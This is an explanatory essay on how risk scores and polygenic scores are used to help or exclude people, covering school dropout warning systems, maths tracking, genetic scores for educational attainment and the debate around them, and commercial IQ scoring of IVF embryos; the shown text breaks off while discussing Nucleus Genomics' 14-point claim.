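# Predictions about people that can be used to help or to exclude: genetic scores, risk models and AI

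## What it means to predict something about a person, and three ways to restrict it

A risk score estimates, from the records of other people, how likely a person is to do something or to have something happen to them. Suppose a score marks a ten-year-old as likely to struggle with mathematics. One school may find the child a tutor, while another may put the child in a slower class from which the advanced courses are hard to reach.

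Many institutions use numbers like this one. Schools estimate which students will drop out, lenders which borrowers will default, child welfare agencies which children are in danger, and some police forces have tried to estimate who will commit a crime. Geneticists add up the small statistical effects of many DNA variants into polygenic scores, some of which predict how far a person will go in school. Researchers have long argued about how accurate such predictions are and whether they are fair to every group. A second argument is about whether a society can use a prediction to give a student a tutor without also using it to put the student in a slower class, and what kind of rule could allow the first use and prevent the second.

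### From past records to a decision

A complete example is the Dropout Early Warning System, which Wisconsin's education department launched in 2012 for the state's public schools. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studies the system using nearly a decade of data. Every year the department trains a statistical model on the records of the five most recent cohorts of students whose outcomes it already knows. The model uses more than forty facts about each student and school, including test scores, family income, race and school size. The department then applies the model to current students in grades 5 to 8 (roughly ages ten to fourteen) to estimate each student's probability of finishing high school on time, as a score between 0 and 1.

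The department then labels students "high risk" if their scores fall below a cut-off of 0.785 even after adding a margin of about 0.03. About 11 per cent of students get this label. School counsellors can see the labels on a website and may respond with counselling, tutoring or something else. The department recommends that they start with the high-risk group, but does not require it.

The last two steps are choices that a school cannot settle with more data. The department picked 0.785 early in the programme to get a suitable number of students into each category, and another state could pick a different figure. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) asks whether a school should step in when a student's chance of dropping out is 51 per cent, or only when it is 90. School systems answer this differently, and no standard exists.

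The deployer is the person or institution that takes the final step of acting on a prediction, as distinct from whoever built the model. In Wisconsin, the department builds the model and the schools act on its predictions. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, while a deployer uses it under its own authority. *Recital 13* adds that this use may affect people other than the deployer, as it does in most of the cases that cause trouble.

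### Base rate, precision and recall

In a hypothetical district of 1,000 pupils, 100 will fail mathematics next year. The base rate, the share of the whole scored population that has the outcome, is 10 per cent. A model flags 150 pupils, and 60 of them go on to fail. Its precision, the share of flagged people who have the predicted outcome, is 60 out of 150, or 40 per cent. Its recall, the share of people with the outcome whom the model flagged, is 60 out of 100, or 60 per cent. The model misses 40 pupils who fail and flags 90 who pass. A looser cut-off would catch some of the 40, but would usually also flag more pupils who pass.

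The same model could be used in a district where only 10 pupils in 1,000 will fail. If it still flags 60 per cent of the pupils who fail and 10 per cent of those who pass, it will flag 6 pupils who fail and 99 who pass. Although the model hasn't changed, its precision drops from 40 per cent to about 6 per cent.

The effect is just as large with real base rates. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies and then calculates how a model slightly better than the typical one would perform in different populations. This hypothetical model is ten times as likely to flag someone who has the outcome as someone who does not. Its precision is 0.1 per cent for suicide in the general population, where the base rate is about 1 in 10,000 a year. Among people recently treated in hospital for self-harm, its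 precision is 17 per cent for suicide and 66 per cent for repeated self-harm, which has a base rate of 16 per cent.

Wisconsin's precision is closer to that of the first invented district. Nearly 97 per cent of students labelled low-risk graduate on time, compared with 83 per cent of those labelled moderate-risk and just under 70 per cent of those labelled high-risk. The labels do separate students into groups with different graduation rates, but most of the students labelled high-risk still graduate on time.

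How much a wrong prediction harms someone depends on what the deployer does to that person. In the textbook chapter *Bias and Fairness*, Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani distinguish punitive from assistive interventions. When a high score means jail, mistakes harm the people the model wrongly flagged, but when it means a food subsidy, they mostly harm people in need whom the model missed. *Case Study: Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (2020) applies this distinction to reoffending, where most of the fairness debate has been about bail and sentencing. Its model was meant for offering social services, so the paper compared recall across racial groups to see who would miss out on the offer.

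### What a score leaves open

Perdomo and colleagues describe an early warning system as a procedure that ranks students, after which somebody chooses a cutoff. Wisconsin's scores consistently understate students' chances of graduating, but they rank students reasonably well, though less well across groups. Among students who graduated at a rate of 80 per cent, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students had scores closer to 0.6. A counsellor starting with the lowest scores would reach the White students first, although both groups were at equal risk. This error would disadvantage non-White students if the list decided who got help, and White students if it decided who went into a lower track.

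Since the 2010–11 school year, Wake County, North Carolina, has used a prediction to assign pupils to maths tracks. The software company SAS uses past test results to calculate the probability that a pupil will pass the state's first algebra exam, and the district recommends pupils with a probability of 70 per cent or more for a faster sequence that reaches algebra by eighth grade. *Middle School Math Acceleration and Equitable Access to 8th Grade Algebra* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) explains that the district wanted the rule to make placement fairer, because officials thought race and family income were influencing teachers' and counsellors' recommendations. Under the new rule, race and income had much less effect on who got into the faster classes, prior academic skill had more, and enrolment of Black, Hispanic and lower-income pupils rose. The *Middle School Mathematics Placement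 Guidelines 2025-2026* keep the 70 per cent cut-off, now as one of several ways to qualify. A parent or teacher may ask the principal to move a pupil up, but only a parent may ask for a lower placement.

A Wisconsin student with a low predicted chance of success gets priority for help, while a Wake County pupil with a low predicted chance stays in the ordinary class unless the pupil qualifies another way, through a test score or a waiver.

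Agreeing to help people does not ensure that the help works. Perdomo and colleagues compared students just either side of the cut-off and estimated that the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by about 5 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise, so the label may have had no effect. Education Week (2024) reported on a study of one large school district in which chronically absent students from high-income families came to school more after an early warning system flagged them, while lower-income students showed no benefit. The study's author, Canbolat, pointed out that poorer students more often miss school because of work, caring for siblings, or unstable housing or transport. An alert does not remove these causes. Such systems are still in ordinary use. For example, the Massachusetts education department (DESE) uses its *Early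 Warning Indicator System (EWIS)* to assign students high, moderate or low risk levels for the 2026–27 school year.

### Supportive and exclusionary use

Supportive use means using a prediction to decide whom to offer help, which the person may decline. Exclusionary use means using it to refuse someone, charge them more, or investigate, remove or watch them. The terms describe what happens to the person and do not judge anyone's motives. Wake County's cut-off is exclusionary for the pupil at 65 per cent, but it also opened classes to pupils whom the old system had passed over.

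Two American universities sought to improve their retention figures by identifying students at risk of dropping out, one to help them stay and the other to encourage them to leave early. Georgia State University's *Advisement GPS* (2014) describes a system that draws on more than 2 million past grades and has over 700 alerts for students who have strayed off the path to graduation. Advisers then step in, with a good deal of freedom in how they help. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) uses a randomised trial there to examine how advisers apply information about students that the algorithm lacks. At Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland, president Simon Newman planned to use a survey, rather than a statistical model, to identify 20 to 25 at-risk freshmen within weeks of their arrival and, as Marketplace (2016) reported, invite them to leave with a refund. According to The New Republic's *This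 university compares at-risk students to cuddly bunnies*, the purpose was to have them leave before a federal deadline after which they would count as drop-outs.

Newman's plan was formally an offer that a freshman could decline, which blurs the line between the two uses. The line blurs more seriously in child protection. Teachers and other professionals sometimes report a family hoping to get it practical support, even when they do not believe that anyone is abusing the child. Any help comes with the threat that the agency will take the children away, according to a summary of Kelley Fong's research on The Society Pages, a sociology site. Fong's *Getting Eyes in the Home* treats these investigations as a form of state surveillance of family life. Parents can hardly refuse an offer from an agency with that power, and some become wary of schools and doctors who might refer them to it.

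Exclusion can also be meant as help, as when an institution refuses a person something for their own good. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), a lender must assess a consumer's creditworthiness before agreeing a loan, and must do so "in the interest of the consumer", to prevent over-indebtedness. The directive applies from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). An applicant who is refused a loan may not feel protected. OpenAI also restricts some users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, for their own protection. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed and what time of day the user is active. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, the company adds safeguards. An adult whom the model mistakes for a teenager gets an email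 and a prompt, and can remove the restrictions by proving their age, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. A protective refusal is much easier to defend when the person has a quick way to reverse it, which a rejected borrower seldom has.

### Three kinds of rule

People who want the help without the exclusion have proposed rules at three different points.

The simplest rule is not to make the prediction. Many clinical guidelines strongly discourage doctors from sorting patients into high and low suicide risk. Spittal and colleagues found the newer models no better than the old questionnaires and saw no reason to change this advice. They recommend that every patient treated in hospital for self-harm get an assessment of needs and proper aftercare. Perdomo and colleagues similarly argue that in Wisconsin, sending help to struggling schools and districts would raise graduation rates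 as much as scoring each child does. They warn against applying this conclusion to places as different as New York City.

A use-based restriction lets a prediction or data exist but forbids certain uses of it. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation on health records, allows researchers and others to reuse patients' data. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems*, it also prohibits using the data to make discriminatory decisions about matters such as insurance premiums and job offers.

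An institutional purpose test grants access only to certain kinds of organisation for a stated purpose, with a check before or after access. The same regulation contains such a test. In each country, a health data access body admits only authorised persons, and only for purposes that the regulation lists, such as scientific research or official statistics, according to SPMS (2025), the shared-services agency of Portugal's health ministry. The *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (2026), from TEHDAS2, a joint project of European health agencies, gives the officials who do the checking guidance on allowed purposes and prohibited uses. The regulation takes effect in stages from March 2027, so nobody yet knows how well either rule will work.

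Both rules guard against purpose drift, the later use of data or a prediction for a purpose other than the original one. Drift can happen without a leak or a sale, and sometimes the same staff who collected the data or built the prediction reuse it.

### Five things to find out about any case

To compare cases, a reader needs to know who predicted what, for whom and under which rule, and what happened when someone broke that rule. This enforcement record includes complaints, findings and penalties, as well as breaches that went unnoticed.

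Navigate, advising software that more than 500 American schools were using in 2021, shows why all five matter. It predicted how likely a student was to drop out if they stayed in their chosen major. The education company EAB made the predictions for university advisers and marketed the product as a way to direct scarce resources to the students who needed them most. But The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops "Race" from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) described a feature that also showed advisers how a student's risk might fall in a different, "less risky" field. At the universities whose data the reporters obtained, Black students got high-risk scores at two to four times the rate of White students. The Markup observed that this disparity might have been less worrying if the scores had been used only to give those students more support. Faculty members told its reporter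 that the software encouraged them to steer high-risk students away from mathematics and science and towards easier majors.

EAB intended "to provide the best support for their students", but The Markup describes no rule or check that held advisers to that intention. Few advisers had any training in what the scores meant, and administrators at several universities, including Texas A&M, did not know that race was one of the variables. After the report appeared, Texas A&M removed the scores from its advisers' screens and asked EAB for models without race, while the University of Houston made no changes.

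## Genetic scores for education: the dispute over helping and sorting pupils

Wisconsin's dropout model can only score children who already have some years of school records. A polygenic score needs only a DNA sample, and because a person's DNA stays the same from conception, a laboratory could calculate the score for a newborn. Some psychologists see this as a chance to help children before they fall behind, while their critics expect schools to use the scores to sort pupils.

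Morris, Davies and Davey Smith (2020), in *Can education be personalised using pupils' genetic data?*, reported growing calls to tailor schooling to pupils' DNA, for instance by finding those who need more support, but identified no policy that relied on it. There is so far no enforcement record to examine, so the dispute is about what the scores can do and how schools would be likely to use them.

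### From three million people to one number

Most human DNA is the same in everyone, but at millions of places a single letter commonly differs from person to person. Geneticists call each such difference a variant. Everyone inherits one set of DNA from each parent, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given letter at each place.

A genome-wide association study tests genetic variants one at a time. For each variant, researchers estimate how average time in education changes with each extra copy of one DNA letter, after adjusting for sex, year of birth and broad ancestry. That estimate becomes the variant's weight in the genetic score. Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, did this for about 10 million variants in 3,037,499 people of European ancestry, three-quarters of whom came from the database of the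 DNA-testing company 23andMe. They found 3,952 variants whose link with schooling passed the field's very strict statistical threshold. An extra copy of a typical one is associated with only about 1.4 weeks more schooling.

People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a plain sum would count the same signal several times. Software corrects the weights for this. To score a new person, researchers multiply each weight by the number of copies the person carries and add up the results, a formula that *Associations of genetic variants for educational success with risk and time preferences* also sets out:

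score = Σ (weight × number of copies)

Suppose only three variants mattered, with weights of 1.4, 0.9 and −2.0 weeks per copy. A pupil with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third would score 2.8 + 0.9 = 3.7 weeks. A pupil with none of the first, one of the second and two of the third would score 0.9 − 4.0 = −3.1 weeks. Real scores add up around a million such terms, because variants too weak to pass the threshold alone still carry some information together. Researchers then express the total in standard deviations from the average, so a pupil at +1 scores higher than about 84 per cent of people. They can calculate the score without knowing how any variant comes to be linked with schooling.

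### What 14 per cent means for one pupil

Okbay and colleagues tested their score on Americans of European ancestry whom they had left out of the original study. It explained 17.0 per cent of the variation in years of schooling in a group followed since adolescence and 12.9 per cent among people over 50, with an average of 14.3 per cent. In the younger group, 7.3 per cent of those in the lowest tenth of scores had a college degree, compared with 70.7 per cent of those in the highest tenth.

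That contrast makes the score look more predictive for any one person than it is. The correlation between score and schooling is the square root of 0.14, or about 0.37, so pupils whose score is one standard deviation below average have an expected schooling 0.37 standard deviations below average. Their actual schooling varies widely around that point because of everything the score leaves out, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.14), or 0.93. To finish above average, a pupil has to exceed the expected level by more than 0.37 ÷ 0.93 = 0.40 of these smaller standard deviations. If schooling followed a bell curve, about 34 per cent of these pupils would do so. Even among pupils two standard deviations below average, in the bottom 2 or 3 per cent of scores, about one in five would finish above average.

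These figures are approximate because years of schooling cluster at graduation points. But Okbay and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own data, writing that the score "cannot be used to meaningfully predict" how far an individual will go in education.

Later studies have mostly applied the 2022 weights to new outcomes. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, by Yujing Lin and colleagues at King's College London, uses them on twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996. The score explained 10 per cent of the variation in primary school achievement and 18 per cent in GCSEs, the national exams at 16, but only 7 per cent in A-level grades at 18 and 2 per cent in university grades. VU Amsterdam's *DNA is as strongly linked to school performance as parents' education* (2026) reports on research by Alexandra Starr and Elsje van Bergen, in which DNA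 and parents' education had about equally strong links with children's results. Its headline adds that DNA cannot predict a child's future.

### What else the score picks up

A genetic variant can be associated with longer schooling without affecting the person who carries it. Parents with many such variants tend to have stayed in education longer themselves, and they pass on books and expectations as well as DNA. People also tend to have children with partners of similar schooling. Groups with different ancestry may differ in both their variants and their circumstances. For example, a study of chopstick use would find many associated variants that are more common among Asians than among other people, although culture explains the habit.

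Comparing siblings helps separate these influences, because siblings share parents and a home, and chance decides which half of each parent's DNA each child gets. If the sibling with the higher score also goes further in school, family background cannot be the reason. Okbay and colleagues studied about 53,000 people with siblings in the data and 3,500 with both parents. They found that the score's effect fell to 56 per cent of its size in the general population, compared with 91 per cent for a height score. Because predictive power is proportional to the square of the effect, about 31 per cent of the score's power, or roughly 4 of its 14 percentage points, came from the child's own genes.

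On these figures, if two sisters' scores differ by one standard deviation, the sister with the higher score is expected to get about 0.21 standard deviations more schooling. If siblings' schooling correlates at around 0.5, the sister with the lower score will still get more schooling about 41 times in 100.

Newer studies also find a large gap between a score's effect in the population and its effect within families, though the size of the gap varies. Among the 3,306 non-identical twin pairs from England and Wales, the score's effect on school achievement within pairs was roughly half to two-thirds of its effect in the population. Allowing for the family's social and economic status closed the gap for achievement and years of schooling, but the twin researchers warn against reading much into this, since parents' education is a large part of how they measure status. In *Family-GWAS reveals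 effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the weights from family data and found that, for education, the new weights correlate only about 0.69 with the ordinary ones. A more precise version of the ordinary study would therefore not make its score measure only the effects of a child's own genes. *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* reports that, in a Norwegian cohort, only one of 26 variants linked to school achievement still passed the significance threshold after researchers adjusted for parents' DNA. Part of that drop is due to lower precision, as the standard errors were 37 per cent larger in the family comparison.

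Scores for intelligence are more disputed. Tobias Wolfram and colleagues at the company Herasight built a new score whose effect kept about 88 per cent of its size when siblings were compared, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026). Okbay and colleagues had found 82 per cent for cognitive performance. The twin study, using a different score, found only 51 to 60 per cent for general ability. A summary on the forum of an IQ-test company, also titled *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, gives the Herasight score's correlation with intelligence as 0.45, which would mean it explains about 20 per cent of the variation. Outsiders can check other findings in the paper but not this accuracy, because Herasight has not published the details of its algorithm.

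Whether the family component is a flaw depends on how the score is used. Lin (2026), in *What do polygenic scores really predict?*, argues that anyone who wants to predict an outcome should keep it, because family circumstances matter a great deal to people's lives. That makes sense for a school looking for children to help, since a child whose score is low partly because the family is poor may need a tutor all the more. But a school that used the score to choose pupils for an advanced class would penalise that child for the family's poverty while believing it was measuring talent.

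### Pupils unlike those in the study

Genetic scores for education have poor portability, meaning that they are much less accurate in groups other than the one they were built on. When Okbay and colleagues applied their score to two samples of Americans of African ancestry, it explained 1.3 and 2.3 per cent of the variation in schooling. That is 11 and 15 per cent, respectively, of its accuracy among people of European ancestry. By the same calculation, 44 or 45 per cent of pupils in these groups whose score is one standard deviation below average would still get more schooling than average. If the score had no predictive value, the figure would be 50 per cent.

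Some of the loss of accuracy arises because populations differ in how common genetic variants are and in which variants tend to be inherited together. Okbay and colleagues found that these differences explain only part of the loss, and that they leave more of it unexplained for education than for height or body mass. Other possible causes they list include differences in people's environments and in how those environments correlate with their genes.

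Larger studies of other populations will help with the first problem. According to the People's Daily article *西湖大学の最新研究、「勉強の才能」は33カ所の遺伝的変異部位に関連* (2026), the largest such study of schooling in East Asians so far, led by Yang Jian of Westlake University in China, covered about 450,000 participants and found 33 places in the genome linked to schooling. The European study was nearly seven times as large and found thousands.

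A score developed in one place can also be less reliable in another, even where people have similar ancestry. *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement* (2026) attributes between 10 and 65 per cent of the scores' predictions to environmental confounding, meaning family circumstances that correlate with the genetic variants. The share did not vary consistently with children's ages, or with whether a country divides pupils among different types of school or teaches them together. An education ministry therefore could not know in advance how much of a score's predictions would reflect family background in its own schools.

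In a district with pupils of different ancestries, the ranking would therefore be informative for only some of them. Whether the district gave tutors to the lowest-ranked pupils or places in advanced classes to the highest-ranked, its choices among African-American pupils would be little better than random. Wisconsin's dropout scores have the same problem to a lesser degree.

### The case for an early warning from DNA

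Plomin and von Stumm (2021), in *Polygenic scores*, make the boldest argument for using the scores on individuals. They say prediction is valuable without explanation. A school that wants to know which children are likely to struggle does not need to know whether the signal comes from their genes, their parents' choice of partner or the family's position in society. They add that DNA, unlike a test result, cannot be a consequence of bad teaching, and that the score predicts adult traits as well at birth as in adulthood, so it could prompt help before a problem appears. *The next 10 years of behavioural genomic research* makes the same case for mental health, and forecasts that within a decade scores will be used in childhood to predict adults' vulnerabilities.

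Plomin and von Stumm also object to the standard that critics apply to genetic scores. Ratings by Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, explain only 4 per cent of the variation in pupils' exam results at 16, yet parents use them to choose schools. Genetic scores explained 15 per cent when they wrote. Among people in the lowest tenth of scores, 25 per cent go to university, compared with 75 per cent in the highest tenth.

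On those last figures, if half of a year group of 1,000 go to university and the school flags the lowest-scoring 100 as unlikely to, 75 of the flagged pupils will not go. The flag's precision is therefore 75 per cent, against a base rate of 50 per cent. But the school would flag just 75 of the 500 pupils who will not go, a recall of 15 per cent.

The comparison with Ofsted ratings also leaves out the information a school holds on its own pupils. Morris and colleagues compared a genetic score with that kind of information in a British cohort whose DNA and exam results they could link. Their score, from an earlier and smaller study, explained 12.9 per cent of the variation in results at 16, beyond age and sex. Parents' education explained 19 per cent, and test results at 14, together with age and sex, explained 65 per cent. If a head teacher tried to pick the future top tenth by taking the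 pupils with the highest genetic scores, 24 per cent of those picked would be in the top tenth. With school and family information from age 11, 51 per cent would be. Once Morris and colleagues had allowed for everything schools already knew, the genetic score was close to useless for finding high achievers, with an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.56 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 2022 weights would do somewhat better, but the 18 per cent they explain is still far below the 65 per cent explained by test results at 14, age and sex.

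Supporters' strongest argument for an early warning is that it lets schools act before there are any test results, but genetic scores predict less at young ages. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, followed some 10,000 white British children and found that a score for general ability predicted almost nothing in infancy and a modest amount in childhood, rising to 12 per cent of the variation by early adulthood. Dolan (2026), in *The link between genes and kids' IQ shifts as they grow up*, reports that prediction similarly improved between the ages of 4 and 16 in another study of British children. A nursery would therefore learn little from DNA about which four-year-olds will need help this year, and would get only a weak forecast of how they might do at 25. Morris and colleagues found that, at age 7, the score was slightly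 worse at identifying high achievers than parents' education or social class, which a school can learn by asking.

At age 7, the score explained an additional 4.8 percentage points of the variation beyond the characteristics schools routinely record. Unlike parental education, it can differ between brothers and sisters, so it could identify a child who would be missed using family background alone. Nobody has shown that a school could do anything useful with the extra information. Even Wisconsin's high-risk label, which is based on far better predictors, may have had no effect.

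### Harden's three positions on a mathematics class

In *The genetic lottery* (2021), Kathryn Paige Harden, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues for a different use. She distinguishes three attitudes to genetic differences between people. The eugenic position treats them as proof that social inequality is natural and uses DNA to assign people to social positions. The genome-blind position treats genetic data as a threat to equality and opposes both studying the link between genes and social outcomes and using it. Harden calls her own position anti-eugenic. She welcomes the research on condition that people use it to reduce inequality.

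She draws five principles from it. Researchers should use genetic data to stop wasting money and effort on measures that do not work. Institutions should use it to widen people's opportunities rather than classify them. They should also use it to include people rather than shut them out. Nobody should mistake genetic luck for merit. And people should judge social arrangements as if they did not know which genes they would be born with, a test in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls.

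Harden's worked example is mathematics in American high schools. *Genetic associations with mathematics tracking and persistence in secondary school* (Harden, Domingue and colleagues, 2020) combined DNA and school transcripts for 3,635 pupils of European ancestry who were in high school in 1994–95. The course pupils took at 14 largely determined which mathematics courses they took later. Of those who started in geometry or above, 44 per cent completed calculus, compared with 4 per cent of those who started in first-year algebra. Pupils with higher genetic scores were more likely to start in geometry or above and to keep taking mathematics once it became optional. Adjusting for family and school status weakened the link between genetic scores and course placement by only about a fifth.

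An administrator with eugenic views would see this as a reason to test pupils' DNA and assign them to courses. A genome-blind critic would say that nobody should have done the study. Harden proposes using the score to compare schools. She reasons that pupils with the same score started from a similar point, so a difference in how far they get suggests that something in their surroundings is responsible. Ordinary test scores are worse for this purpose because earlier schooling has already affected them.

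The researchers measured a school's status by the share of pupils whose mothers had finished high school, and counted how many times pupils moved up to a more advanced course after their first year. In low-status schools, pupils with an average genetic score moved up 1.6 times. In high-status schools, only pupils with scores one and a half standard deviations below average, around the bottom 7 per cent, moved up that few times. The gap also appeared among pupils with scores in the top 2 per cent, of whom 31 per cent were expected to take calculus in a high-status school and 24 per cent in a low-status one.

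These results are weaker evidence about schools than they first appear. The pupils were not randomly assigned to schools, and families whose children attend high-status schools may differ in ways that a score explaining a seventh of the variation cannot capture. Among siblings, the one with the higher score was no more likely to persist, although the researchers note that the sibling sample was small. The study also could not identify how the high-status schools kept their low scorers in mathematics. Harden regards it as a first step and says much work remains before such research can lead to school reform.

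### What the critics answer

In *Lottery, luck, or legacy*, a review of Harden's book, Graham Coop and Molly Przeworski criticize the book's genetic premises. Harden treats heritability, the share of variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences, as a measure of how much of that variation those differences cause. Geneticists have argued against that reading for decades. Estimates of heritability for schooling run from 17 per cent to more than 40 per cent, depending on the method's assumptions and the sample, and most participants in the underlying studies are of European ancestry and better off than average. The sibling comparisons answer part of this criticism by showing that some of the score's effect comes from the child's own DNA, but they also show that most of its predictive power for schooling comes from elsewhere.

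This objection weakens the mathematics study less than it might seem. Harden's comparison needs a score that identifies pupils who were similar before high school, and a score that also picks up some family background still helps with that. But two pupils with the same score should be described as having a similar mixture of genes and circumstances, rather than equal genetic potential.

Kevin Bird, an evolutionary biologist, argues in his review that Harden fails to show that behavioural genetics can be an asset to the movement for social justice. The mathematics study gives him some support, since its finding that disadvantaged schools lose more of their pupils from mathematics mostly confirms what people already suspected. According to a review of Harden's book in American Scientist, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin has made a similar point about educational data in general, that society has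 the facts but lacks the commitment to share resources fairly. Harden replies that the facts are lacking too, citing reports that the large majority of educational interventions do little good. She is right that good intentions are a poor guide to what works, but a trial that assigns a new maths programme at random can establish whether it works without anyone's DNA. Genetic data might make such trials more precise, which is a more modest benefit than the book promises.

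The reviewer in American Scientist argues that any use of polygenic scores in schools would amount to genetic tracking, because the scores group pupils by presumed ability and not by what they have shown they can do. This is a decisive objection to placing pupils by DNA, since tests are better predictors and pupils can at least study for them. But it does not apply to Harden's study, in which no pupil received a score or was put in a different class because of one.

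The critics' most serious worry is how institutions would later use the scores. *Considerations, Caveats, and Suggestions for the Use of Polygenic Scores* describes a hypothetical system of separate schools for children with high and low scores, and predicts that the high scorers' schools would get more of the money. It also warns that schools might set apart adolescents with a supposed genetic risk of bad behaviour and so strengthen stereotypes about them. These are political predictions, and tracking in American schools makes them somewhat plausible. In Harden's data, pupils who started in the lowest mathematics classes had a 1 per cent chance of reaching calculus.

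Harden shares the fear, and insists in her book that policy must prevent a "genetic" underclass, shut out of housing, lending or insurance because of inherited traits. But the five principles are guidance for well-meaning people and contain no rule that would stop anyone else. They do not specify who would check a school's use of a score, or what would happen to a school that broke them.

Her criticism of the genome-blind position is stronger. A ban on genetic information, by itself, leaves the rest of the system unchanged. A district that could not use DNA could still place pupils by predicted test results, as Wake County does, and a pupil with a low genetic score would often end up in the same class either way. The ban would remove one input to the decision without reducing the disadvantage of being placed in a lower class.

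A reviewer for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2022) finds Harden's political theory "basically right" but doubts that her book will persuade its opponents. The reviewer believes she leaves out a distinction within left-wing thought that explains why so many on the left find inherited mental differences troubling.

### Comparing schools and judging a child

A genetic score for education can be accurate enough for a researcher comparing schools even when it is far too inaccurate for a head teacher sorting individual pupils. Its prediction of a single pupil's schooling is typically off by about 0.93 standard deviations, hardly better than the full standard deviation from guessing that every pupil is average. For the average of 100 pupils, chance errors largely cancel, and the typical error falls to about 0.09. Errors shared by the pupils of one school do not cancel, and the researcher looks for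 these because they may reflect something the school does.

Helping and sorting pupils draw on the same capability in the early warning that Plomin and von Stumm want, but not in Harden's proposal. Choosing which child gets a tutor and choosing which child goes into the lower class both require a judgement about that child, and the same ranked list can be used for both. The two choices differ only in the harm a mistake does. A child who did not need the tutor loses some free time, while a child wrongly placed below geometry at 14 loses most of the chance of taking calculus.

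The two kinds of capability are also harder to separate than the arithmetic suggests. Researchers publish their weights for others to use, as Tan and colleagues did for 34 traits. Anyone with those weights and a child's DNA can calculate the child's score, whatever the study was for. Harden's kind of research would need to hold DNA only from volunteers and would not need to tell any school who they were. That limits what a school could do with the DNA, but not what a company could do with the published weights and a customer's saliva.

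A weak genetic score can still be used to sort pupils, because an institution that selects many people can benefit from a predictor that is often wrong about individuals. In Morris and colleagues' example, selecting by DNA found 24 future high achievers for every 100 places, compared with 10 by lottery. A selective school that knew nothing else about its applicants might find that useful. Schools today have little reason to use the scores, because their own records predict achievement better.

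That restraint disappears when the choice is made before a child has sat any test, because the records don't exist yet. *Should genetics play a role in education?* (Williamson, 2025) describes how one company, Nucleus Genomics, already markets IQ as one of the traits it can assess in embryos.

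## Genetic scores for choosing embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and clinics usually transfer one at a time to the womb, so someone has to choose which to transfer first. An embryo has no school records, so a weak genetic score may be the only forecast parents have of its abilities.

Clinics first tested embryos for diseases caused by a single gene, later for missing or extra chromosomes in patients with fertility problems, and then for the sex the parents preferred, according to *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*. For each of these tests, an embryologist removes a few cells and a laboratory reads their DNA. The review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* reports that laboratories can now affordably read variants across an embryo's whole genome. These data are enough to calculate a genetic score with published weights.

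### What companies sell in 2026

Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, names four start-ups that score embryos for IVF patients: Genomic Prediction, Nucleus Genomics, Herasight and Orchid. At least two, Nucleus and Herasight, offer scores for intelligence, according to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*. Intelligence gets most of the publicity among behavioural traits, but screening also covers autism and depression, which PET's *Polygenic embryo screening* lists alongside cancers and diabetes.

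Nucleus has advertised the most aggressively, with the slogan "Have your best baby" across a New York subway station. It launched its embryo service with Genomic Prediction in June 2025. A couple sends Nucleus DNA data for up to 20 embryos, Nucleus scores each one, and the couple chooses. The service costs about $6,000 on top of IVF, according to Komando's *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (2026). CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) lists predictions for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, plus height, body mass index, hair colour, eye colour and intelligence. At launch the list also included baldness and left-handedness, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*.

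Such a list puts very different kinds of evidence side by side. Anyone who inherits the sickle-cell mutation from both parents will develop the disease, and biologists know why. Porneso points out that most of the variants in a score for height or IQ lie in stretches of DNA with no known function.

Other companies combine many risks into one number. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes an "embryo health score" from Genomic Prediction and a longevity index from Herasight. Herasight told the blog that most people gain one to four years of healthy life from its index. When the blogger tried it on a set of twenty embryos, the healthiest gained 1.66 years.

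Nucleus attributes its newest scores to artificial intelligence. The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* argues that such products use very little AI, because their core is the weighted sum that researchers use for any polygenic score.

### Where the 14 points come from

In September 2026 Nucleus presented a set of models called Vitruvian. InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026) reported in November that Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, had claimed on X that the intelligence model could "optimise" an embryo's DNA by up to 14 IQ points. The number comes from a technical document Nucleus published in September. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the document gives 14.3 points as the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, and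 10.8 points for five embryos. The top embryo of ten is expected to have an advantage of about 7.2 points over an average one.

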